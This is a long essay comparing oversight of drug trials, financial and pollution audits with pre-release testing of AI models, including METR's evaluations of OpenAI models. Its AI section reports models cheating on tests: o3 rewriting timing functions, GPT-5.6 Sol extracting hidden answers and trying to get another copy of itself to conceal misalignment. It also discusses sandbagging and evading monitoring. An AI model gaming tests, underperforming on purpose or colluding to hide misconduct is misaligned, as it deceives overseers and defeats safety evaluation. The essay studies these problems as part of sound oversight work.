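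The trial was meant to determine whether any increase in cardiovascular risk was below 40%, but it stopped too early to do so. The halfway results had ruled out only a doubling of risk. *Beyond Weight Loss* adds that nonfatal strokes were more common on the drug when the trial closed, with 64% of the planned events recorded, but it draws no firm conclusion from this.

Promising early results can mislead regulators as well as investors. Regulators approved Eli Lilly's drotrecogin alfa, a treatment for severe sepsis, after a trial that ended early because the drug seemed to work. A later trial found no significant benefit, and Lilly withdrew the drug from the US market in 2011.

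The data firewall failed in LIGHT, and the monitoring committee could not repair it. Once patients and doctors believe that a drug protects the heart, patients on placebo have a reason to leave the trial, and those who stay may behave differently. The only remedy left was to publish the less favourable results, which the researchers did in full in 2016. Publication corrected the public record but could not supply the missing half of the trial. Orexigen had a financial reason to publicise good results, and a promise of confidentiality was evidently not enough to restrain it. A committee could offer more protection if its charter limited who at the company may see interim results and named someone outside the company to approve any release.

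### A fight over publication

Remune was a vaccine intended to treat HIV infection rather than prevent it. Its maker, the Immune Response Corporation, sponsored a trial of about 2,500 patients that began in 1996. In May 1999 the monitoring committee advised stopping the trial because the vaccine was not slowing the disease and more time was unlikely to change that. The company followed the committee's advice on this central question and ended the trial.

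The lead investigators, James Kahn of the University of California, San Francisco, and the Harvard statistician Stephen Lagakos, wanted to report that the vaccine had shown no clinical benefit. The company wanted the paper to include its own, more favourable analysis of a smaller group of patients, and it withheld part of the data when the investigators refused. They published anyway, in JAMA in November 2000, using the data they had. The company sought $10 million from the researchers for damaging its business, according to The Nation's *Big Pharma, Bad Science*.

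Companies are right that academics can also misread data, and a subgroup analysis might reveal a benefit that doesn't show in the overall result. But a company that tests enough subgroups will usually find one that did well by luck, which is why researchers are supposed to choose their main analysis beforehand. If Immune Response thought its analysis was sound, it could have published it separately and let readers compare it with the academics' analysis.

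The right to publish held, since the negative result reached doctors, but access to the data did not. The threat of a large claim probably matters more to researchers who have not yet decided whether to speak. The Nation also describes a Toronto scientist who lost her contract over a serious side effect she had identified in deferiprone, a drug for a blood disorder. A monitoring committee is little help in either case, because its formal work ends with the trial and its members have normally promised to keep what they saw confidential.

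*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* found explicit constraints on publication in 91% of the trials in its sample that industry alone had sponsored. Some of these constraints were reasonable, such as letting the sponsor read a draft and object to errors. More worryingly, in 31% of all the trials in the sample, investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which gives the sponsor something close to editorial control. The sponsor owned the data in every solely industry-sponsored trial where the researchers could determine ownership. None of the consent documents told patients about the data ownership or the limits on publication.

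### A committee that went to the government

Unusually, AstraZeneca did not choose the members of the committee that monitored its US COVID-19 vaccine trial. The US government helped to pay for the trial, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a government research agency, had organised a single committee to monitor it and several other vaccine trials.

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic COVID-19, based on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The trial's monitoring committee had seen more recent data. Late that day it wrote to the company, NIAID and the other government agency involved, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, objecting that the company had used outdated and potentially misleading figures. According to the letter, which soon reached the press, the newer data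 put the vaccine's efficacy between 69% and 74%.

NIAID made the committee's concern public within hours and urged the company to work with the committee on up-to-date figures. AstraZeneca replied that it had fixed the February cut-off in advance and that its newer results were consistent with the announcement. On 25 March it published an analysis of 190 cases, which put efficacy at 76%. In the peer-reviewed paper published that September, the figure was 74%.

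The company had a reasonable statistical defence. A cut-off date set in advance prevents a sponsor from choosing the most flattering moment to report, and the change was small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval around the revised estimate, 68% to 82%, included the original 79%. But a cut-off only decides which cases go into an analysis, and does not entitle a company to announce the result a month later without acknowledging newer data. Regulators and the public were about to make decisions using the original number, and the committee knew that those data made it look too high.

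This was the only one of the four disputes in which a committee got a quick correction, which took three days. The committee succeeded because it could take its concern to NIAID, a government agency that had appointed it, had helped fund the trial, and was willing to speak publicly. NIAID's first statement disclosed no trial results, so the agency could make the concern public without breaching the firewall itself.

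Airing the argument about the vaccine's efficacy in public probably hurt confidence in the vaccine, which several European countries had suspended earlier that month over reports of blood clots. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, called the episode an unforced error by the company but said the vaccine was probably very good. A private correction before the announcement would have been better for everybody. The company might have taken more care to agree its figures with the committee if it had expected the committee to complain.

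### Members' pay, conflicts and legal risk

Being able to go to a regulator is of little use if committee members are reluctant to do so. Klein and colleagues recommend that members have no financial, scientific or operational conflicts with the sponsor, the product or the participating hospitals. Read literally, this would exclude the committee members themselves, since the sponsor pays them. The FDA's advice is easier to apply because it makes an exception for that payment. Klein and colleagues also want members to disclose their interests every year and someone independent to vet them, though they do not specify who. Yearly disclosure matters in a long trial because a member with no ties at the start might later be offered consulting work.

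There seem to be no good figures on what members earn or how often a company appoints the same people again. The fee is probably a small part of most members' income, because they generally have jobs as doctors or academics. But someone who sits on many committees for the same few companies may worry about the next invitation, much as a commercial AI evaluator may worry about the next contract. Klein and colleagues set no limit on repeat appointments, and they recommend a chair with extensive experience of such committees, which makes some repetition inevitable. If members disclosed past appointments as well as current financial interests, outsiders could at least see who works repeatedly for the same company.

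Members also face legal risk. A patient who suffers harm could argue that the committee should have acted sooner, and a company could blame it for ending a promising drug too early. The Remune claim concerned investigators, not committee members, but it shows that a disappointed sponsor may seek compensation. Without protection, a volunteer or modestly paid expert could reasonably hesitate to give unwelcome advice. The usual protection is an indemnity, a promise by the sponsor to cover members' legal costs and any damages. But the company with most reason to resent the advice may then be the one promising to defend the people who gave it. An indemnity should therefore cover claims by the sponsor itself and protect members who raise concerns with regulators in good faith, though insurance from another body would be safer.

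Klein and colleagues also recommend that the committee's minutes record dissenting opinions. A lone member who thinks a trial is dangerous cannot overrule the majority, but a written objection makes it harder for the others to claim later that nobody noticed the problem.

### How often sponsors reject advice

No published study seems to measure how often sponsors reject their monitoring committees' recommendations. The nearest evidence comes from studies of trials that ended early. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* examined 312 discontinued trials in mainland China. Commercial or strategic decisions were the most common reason (84 trials, 26.9%), ahead of lack of efficacy (70 trials, 22.4%). Only 11 trials (about 3.5%) ended on a monitoring committee's advice, mostly because of serious safety concerns.

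Sponsors in that sample stopped trials far more often for business reasons than because a committee had told them to, so CONVINCE may be unusual mainly for its size and publicity. But committees may have ended so few trials because many trials had no committee, or because sponsors stopped for their own reasons before the committee reached a view. Most drugs also do not turn out to be dangerous enough to justify a halt.

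The study covered only discontinued trials, so it cannot show how many sponsors ignored a recommendation to stop and continued. To count them, researchers would need the committees' recommendations and the sponsors' responses from a large sample of trials, including completed ones. Sponsors and committees hold most of these records, so the FDA, which can ask for the minutes, is probably better placed than an academic to do this.

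## Auditors paid by the companies they audit: accounting and pollution control

An auditor checks whether a company's published accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Investors rely on the audit, but the company pays for it, much as a drug company pays the committee that monitors its trial. An accounting firm has more to lose than such a committee from an unhappy client, because one large client can pay it tens of millions of dollars a year.

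Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also hire and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Researchers changed this arrangement for a random half of the factories, then measured both the auditors' honesty and the pollution. Such experiments are rarely possible in accounting.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, audited Enron, a Texas energy company. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. An auditor that also sells consulting may hesitate to tell managers that their accounts are wrong, because it needs the same managers to keep buying its advice. It may also have to judge its own work if it has advised on a deal. Andersen charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses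 out of its accounts, and then audited those accounts.

Andersen's senior staff knew that Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 they discussed a conflict of interest involving Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who was earning money from one of these partnerships. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, judged that Andersen could manage the risks, and decided to keep Enron as a client, according to Fox News (2015). In August an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, told Andersen officials about her serious concerns.

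In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts it would cut the stated value of shareholders' stake by $1.2 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began an inquiry, and Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. Enron went bankrupt in December. Its 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

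A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, on a charge that concerned the documents, not the quality of the audit. Andersen gave up its accounting licences and collapsed, and 28,000 people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that the firm's reputation was already too damaged for it to return.

Nobody has proved that the consulting fees caused the bad audits. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that there was not yet enough information to tell whether high fees had influenced Andersen. Tech Policy Press states more firmly that Andersen ignored problems to avoid upsetting a valuable client. This is plausible, because the people judging the risk at the February meeting were also estimating future fees. But as Antle put it, "If you tell your client 'no'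 too many times, you don't have a client," and $100 million a year would have been tempting even if all of it had been for auditing.

Andersen's size did not protect it either. Enron's fees were a tiny share of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to give up the client to protect its reputation. But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on that one client for much of their standing in the firm. A large AI evaluator with many customers could have the same problem if a few of its staff work with only one developer.

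### What Congress changed in 2002

In July 2002 the US Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, which tried to make auditors more independent in several ways.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the consulting an accounting firm can do for a company it audits. The firm may not keep the company's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, run its internal audits, act as its manager, or provide legal or investment banking services. Other services, such as tax advice, are legal if the company's audit committee approves them in advance and the company tells investors, with an exception for small jobs. These rules limit how much an auditor can earn from a client and stop auditors from checking much of their own work. Apollo Research's monitoring software raises the same issue in AI evaluation.

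The act also took the choice of auditor away from the executives. An audit committee of directors who take no other fees from the company must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The auditor must tell the committee which alternative ways of presenting the figures it discussed with management, and which one it preferred. A finance director can no longer quietly sack an auditor for objecting, or hide the objection from the board. But the committee members are still directors of the company, and they depend on its managers for much of their information.

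Under the rotation rule, the partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years. This breaks up friendships and brings in someone with less reason to defend old decisions. But the accounting firm can stay for decades, and the new partner inherits a client the firm would like to keep. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of rotating the firms themselves, but Congress only ordered a study.

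Auditors may also go easy on a company they hope to join, so the act imposes a cooling-off period. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. The rule covers only the top jobs and lasts only a year, but it gives the company a reason to wait before hiring someone from its audit team for one of those jobs, because otherwise it would have to find another auditor.

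Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that sets auditing standards and inspects accounting firms. It has five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be current or former certified accountants. The SEC appoints the members and approves the board's budget. The board can suspend or expel a firm, or fine it up to $15 million, for deliberate, reckless or repeatedly negligent violations.

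A levy on listed companies pays for the board. Each company's share depends on its market value:

company's fee = total levy × (company's market value ÷ market value of all companies paying)

A company with 0.1% of the total value pays 0.1% of the levy, whatever the board thinks of its auditor. Fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so the board cannot raise its own income by punishing more firms.

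The levy pays for the people who inspect auditors, but the audited company still pays its own auditor. Congress changed who inside the company hires the auditor and added an outside check on the auditor's work, but an accounting firm still loses the fee if it loses the client.

### Whether the reforms improved audits

It is hard to tell how much the act improved audits. It covered almost all companies listed in the US, which left no obvious comparison group of unaffected companies, and it introduced several reforms at once.

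Some of the best evidence comes from abroad, where several governments refused to let the new board inspect accounting firms. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) used this difference to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This suggests that inspection helps, although the countries that refused may have differed in other ways. The study offers little evidence on partner rotation or cooling-off periods.

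Congress did not stop companies from paying their own auditors. Research on credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, gives a reason to worry about that arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so they tested one.

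### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat is one of India's most industrial states and has some of its most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The firm then sends a report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

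This system already had several protections that people recommend for auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and the regulator could ban a firm for false reports. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, a stricter rotation rule than the American one.

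But the audits were so poor that the regulator gave most of them only a token review. Before the experiment, auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Factories that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

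Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering the audits for 2009 and 2010. They started with the small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that appeared to need an audit. They randomly assigned half to a treatment group, then applied the same criteria to both groups to remove factories that didn't qualify. This left 473 factories, 233 in the treatment group and 240 in the control. About nine in ten of those that submitted audits made textiles.

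| | Control factories | Treatment factories |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None until late in the second year, and without warning | A 20% chance for each set of readings, which auditors knew about |
| Pay for accuracy | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, in the second year only |

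Staff from engineering colleges that never audited factories of this kind took the repeat measurements, which the researchers called backchecks. They visited without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers used the backchecks to rank the auditors in the treatment group. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay per audit stayed at 45,000 rupees.

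Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control factories. The researchers used these results only to measure how honest the ordinary audits were, and did not pass them to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

### The effect on auditors' reports

The ordinary audits were largely false. The legal limit for one of the pollutants, particulate matter (the fine dust and soot in chimney gases), was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control factories, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the backchecks did. Auditors reported 7% of these factories as breaking the limit, when the true figure was 59%.

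Auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass and high enough to look realistic. They did this even for some very clean factories, whose true readings were well below the reported ones. This is easier to explain if inventing a number was cheaper than measuring than if the auditors were doing the client a favour.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of backcheck readings at control factories were within the limits, but auditors reported that about 85% were, almost 29 percentage points more. This gap was 23 points smaller in the treatment group, a reduction of about 80%. Some false reporting continued in the treatment group, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

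About 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison if those factories were unusual. But the two groups submitted audits at similar rates, and when Duflo and colleagues adjusted their figures to represent all the factories, the improvement was still 19 points.

Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment factory than at a control factory, so the result cannot be due to better auditors signing up for the new scheme. Auditors who invented readings for paying clients could report honestly when the arrangement rewarded it. This is perhaps the experiment's most useful finding for other industries, because it suggests that choosing auditors of good character matters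 less than most codes of ethics imply.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance.

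The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The cuts came mainly from the dirtiest factories, probably because an honest audit exposed them to a much greater risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's inspectors found a reading of less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under 10% of cases. When the reading was over ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

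The pollution result is weaker than the reporting result because it depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, which is borderline statistically significant. They argue that the extreme readings were real, since those factories had broken the rules before and also had high readings for other pollutants. That seems reasonable, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

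Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They also warn that the improvement might fade over time, for example if auditors began colluding with the people who checked them.

### Why the experiment cannot show which part worked

Every treatment factory had randomly assigned auditors, central payment, backchecks and, in the second year, pay for accuracy. The experiment compared this whole package with the old system, so it does not show how much any one part would have achieved alone. People who cite it as proof that pooled funding works are claiming too much.

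The researchers had too few factories to test the parts separately. Four changes, each of which can be present or absent, give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and 473 factories would have left only about 30 in each. Averaging across the combinations would have helped if each part worked in the same way whatever the others were doing. But the parts probably depend on each other:

- If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some backchecks.
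- If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent numbers as before, or accept a bribe from the factory.
- If assigned auditors had to work for less than the cost of measuring, they would still have a reason to cut corners.

Duflo and colleagues take the timing of changes in reported pollution as evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own. Over the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment factories gradually fell, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at these factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while it stayed flat at control factories. This is suggestive, but the researchers also reassigned auditors that year, and the number of audit firms in the treatment group rose from 18 to 27. The new firms might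 have reported differently even without the bonus.

Backchecks may also have mattered. Late in the second year, auditors who had recently had a factory backchecked became more accurate at control factories, presumably because they realised that somebody might check them there too. The researchers call this evidence tentative. Neither clue isolates the effect of random assignment or the central pool, the parts people most often want to copy.

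### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a chimney emits a definite amount of dust, and two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar measurements. No instrument can measure how likely an AI model is to help someone build a weapon or to act against its developer's wishes. Evaluators choose the tasks, the tools they give the model and how hard they try to draw out dangerous behavior, so two honest teams can reach different conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues describe the methods as still maturing. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence that an AI audit could provide, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

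A second evaluator could still do some kinds of backcheck, such as repeating a sample of the first one's tests on a saved copy of the model. In one respect this would be easier than rechecking a factory, because a saved copy stays the same while a chimney's emissions vary from day to day. Repeating tests would expose invented or careless results, which were the main problem in Gujarat, but it would be much less useful against an evaluator who ran every test properly and then described the results too favorably.

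Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be risky. Without a true value to compare results against, "accurate" would in practice mean "in agreement with the checker". An evaluator who noticed a real danger that everyone else had missed would earn less for reporting it, and other evaluators would learn to stay close to the consensus.

Findings about AI models also go out of date quickly. Financial accounts describe a year that has already ended, but a developer can alter a model soon after an evaluator has tested it. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. An error in a company's accounts tends to come out eventually, when the money runs out, but a dangerous model might never cause a disaster. Evaluators may therefore not build up a track record that would show who was usually right.

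Random assignment also needs many qualified auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the factories in the study, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. But only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and some of those have ties to a particular developer. If three evaluators are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, the random draw is between only two. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, which is difficult when developers are competing for the same experts.

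Changing evaluators frequently also has a drawback. Duflo and colleagues say that assignments of more than a year may be better when an auditor first has to learn a complicated client's books. This would apply strongly to an evaluator working inside an AI developer, who might need months to understand its systems.

Gujarat's factories also had much less choice about being audited than AI developers usually do. A factory that submitted no report risked closure, and in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the factories. Most AI evaluations happen because a developer has agreed to them. Better incentives might make evaluators more honest, but in Gujarat honest audits reduced pollution mainly at factories that were likely to face a heavy penalty. An AI developer that faces no penalty could read an honest report and release the model anyway.

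Audit committees make sense in accounting because false accounts hurt shareholders, whom the directors are supposed to represent. An AI developer's shareholders might gain from an early release, while much of the danger falls on people outside the company. Letting its directors choose the evaluator would be better than leaving the choice to the team that built the model, but they would have less reason to pick a strict evaluator than an audit committee has to pick a strict auditor.

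Making evaluators' income independent of the developer's opinion of them is the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy, because it requires neither a true value nor a large supply of experts. Tech Policy Press has proposed a pooled fund that would choose and pay AI evaluators. The fund would have to pay enough to cover thorough testing, which for an AI agent takes skilled staff and a great deal of computing. If it paid less, evaluators would have the same reason to skip measurements as the auditors who did cheap audits for the factories.

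## Testing AI models before release: short deadlines and dependence on access

The developer decides when a test starts, what the AI evaluator sees and how much it may publish, so more money alone would not make the evaluator thorough. METR takes no fee from developers, so its tests for OpenAI show how much this control matters apart from funding.

### A typical test, step by step

In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for writing software. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, which let OpenAI share technical details that METR could not pass on. METR published an unusually exact diary of the work.

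| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | OpenAI gives METR an early checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model |
| 5 November | METR gains access to reasoning traces, the text the model writes while working through a problem, and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 November | OpenAI supplies a second checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most important questions |
| 11 November | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
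| 12 November | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results, so METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a draft report |
| 19 November | METR publishes |

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but it collected its results for the final model after the warning on 12 November and sent the draft two days later. Even if it kept adding results until publication, it had about a week to test that model.

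METR's main measure was the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected OpenAI's progress over the next six months and concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from such models was very low.

That conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's answers to METR's questions. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. It also said it knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's core results. METR had no time to investigate these answers. It wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true. Written answers are still useful because they leave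 a record if a developer gives a false one.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams then had to approve the report. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and that METR changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to their review. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

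The informal understanding probably works well in ordinary cases, but if METR found something that could delay an expensive release, OpenAI could rely on the contract instead.

In the last step, OpenAI publishes a passage about the evaluation in its system card. METR also publishes its own longer reports, and without them outsiders would know little about these terms.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In 2024 METR clarified that its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude should not be considered auditing, after some people had assumed that it was. It called the projects informal pilots or research collaborations. It had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release.

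METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, also lacked the access it needed to evaluate GPT-4 properly. It could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a particular task, and it did not see the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would need further experiments with the final model. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME in March 2024 that "the evals are not ready."

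METR also reported limits in its testing of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It wrote that its test was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance, and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) quotes both statements to argue for deeper access. METR had also tried only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. It expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

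METR caught o3 cheating in about 1–2% of its attempts, The Decoder reported. In one case, the model replaced the functions that timed its program, so the program appeared to run much faster than it did. A short test can evidently catch crude cheating, but METR could not rule out that o3 was hiding what it could do.

By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had better evidence on both points. It used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a new checklist of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident its results were not misleading.

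The additional access came with limits on publication. OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 report before METR published it, and METR removed some material. METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions were details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions. An evaluator that sees more confidential evidence can reach a better-informed judgement, but it may then need the developer's permission to publish that judgement.

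### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with some safeguards removed. It could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex coding software and updated its answers to some of METR's earlier questions. METR did not publish how long it had access.

The test produced no usable measurement, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

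| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR said it considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended heavily on OpenAI's own evidence.

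OpenAI had told METR about incidents of the model misbehaving inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company that notices and reports such behaviour would probably also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer of these problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

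This reasoning is coherent, and METR published the facts a reader would need to reject it, though a sceptic could call it a generous reading of a model that cheats and hides its misconduct. METR also said that pre-release testing could not show whether models were merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. Finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which an embedded evaluator might have.

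OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post on essentially the same terms as in November. METR again said it had not changed its conclusions, and again noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of them.

### How much time evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

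OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of finished models, but OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. However, OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 system card that the checkpoints tested for that model were not nearly identical to the finished version.

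*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, lists the testing times that companies and evaluators have disclosed. The list should be read with some caution because an AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it. Many companies also disclose no duration.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
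| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | Reportedly under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
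| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures support the claim that evaluators often get only days, but they do not show a steady decline. METR had less than a week with o1-preview months before the Financial Times report, and three weeks with GPT-5 after it. The comparison with GPT-4 is also weak, because OpenAI began recruiting outside testers about seven months before that release but did not say how long any of them had the model.

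OpenAI said its evaluation period for GPT-5.6 was its most extensive yet before a general release, combining human testers with large-scale automated tests. The statement covers the company's whole testing effort and does not show how much time outside evaluators had.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most kinds of test. METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 business days before the release, although the testing took less time. Every other access period in the table is shorter.

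*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators given three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems. They can run existing tests, but usually have no time to design new ones, adapt their software to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that failed. Deeper access can partly make up for the lack of time. For example, an evaluator who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word needs fewer repetitions to get a precise result.

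Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic reported this in the system card. Declining was better than offering a weak reassurance, but it did not delay the release.

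Longer tests also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers must supervise them and may have to postpone a launch. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the evaluator tests something the public never uses. METR had a version of this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though its test lasted only two weeks. Starting the 20 days only once the model is finished would solve this, but the developer would have to hold back a finished product for a month.

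### The developers' case for setting the timetable

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, thinks developers should choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply those assessors should look. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says developers bring them in when testing is most likely to produce meaningful results, taking into account the model, its intended use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications.

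Part of the Forum's argument is that few outsiders can test a frontier model well. Repeating all of the developer's own tests also takes a lot of time and computing. A limited check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous capability, which would free the experts to test riskier models. A fixed four-week test for every small update would probably waste their time.

Security is the other main reason for limiting access, because an outsider with deep access could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. The Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need, after they have shown that they can protect it.

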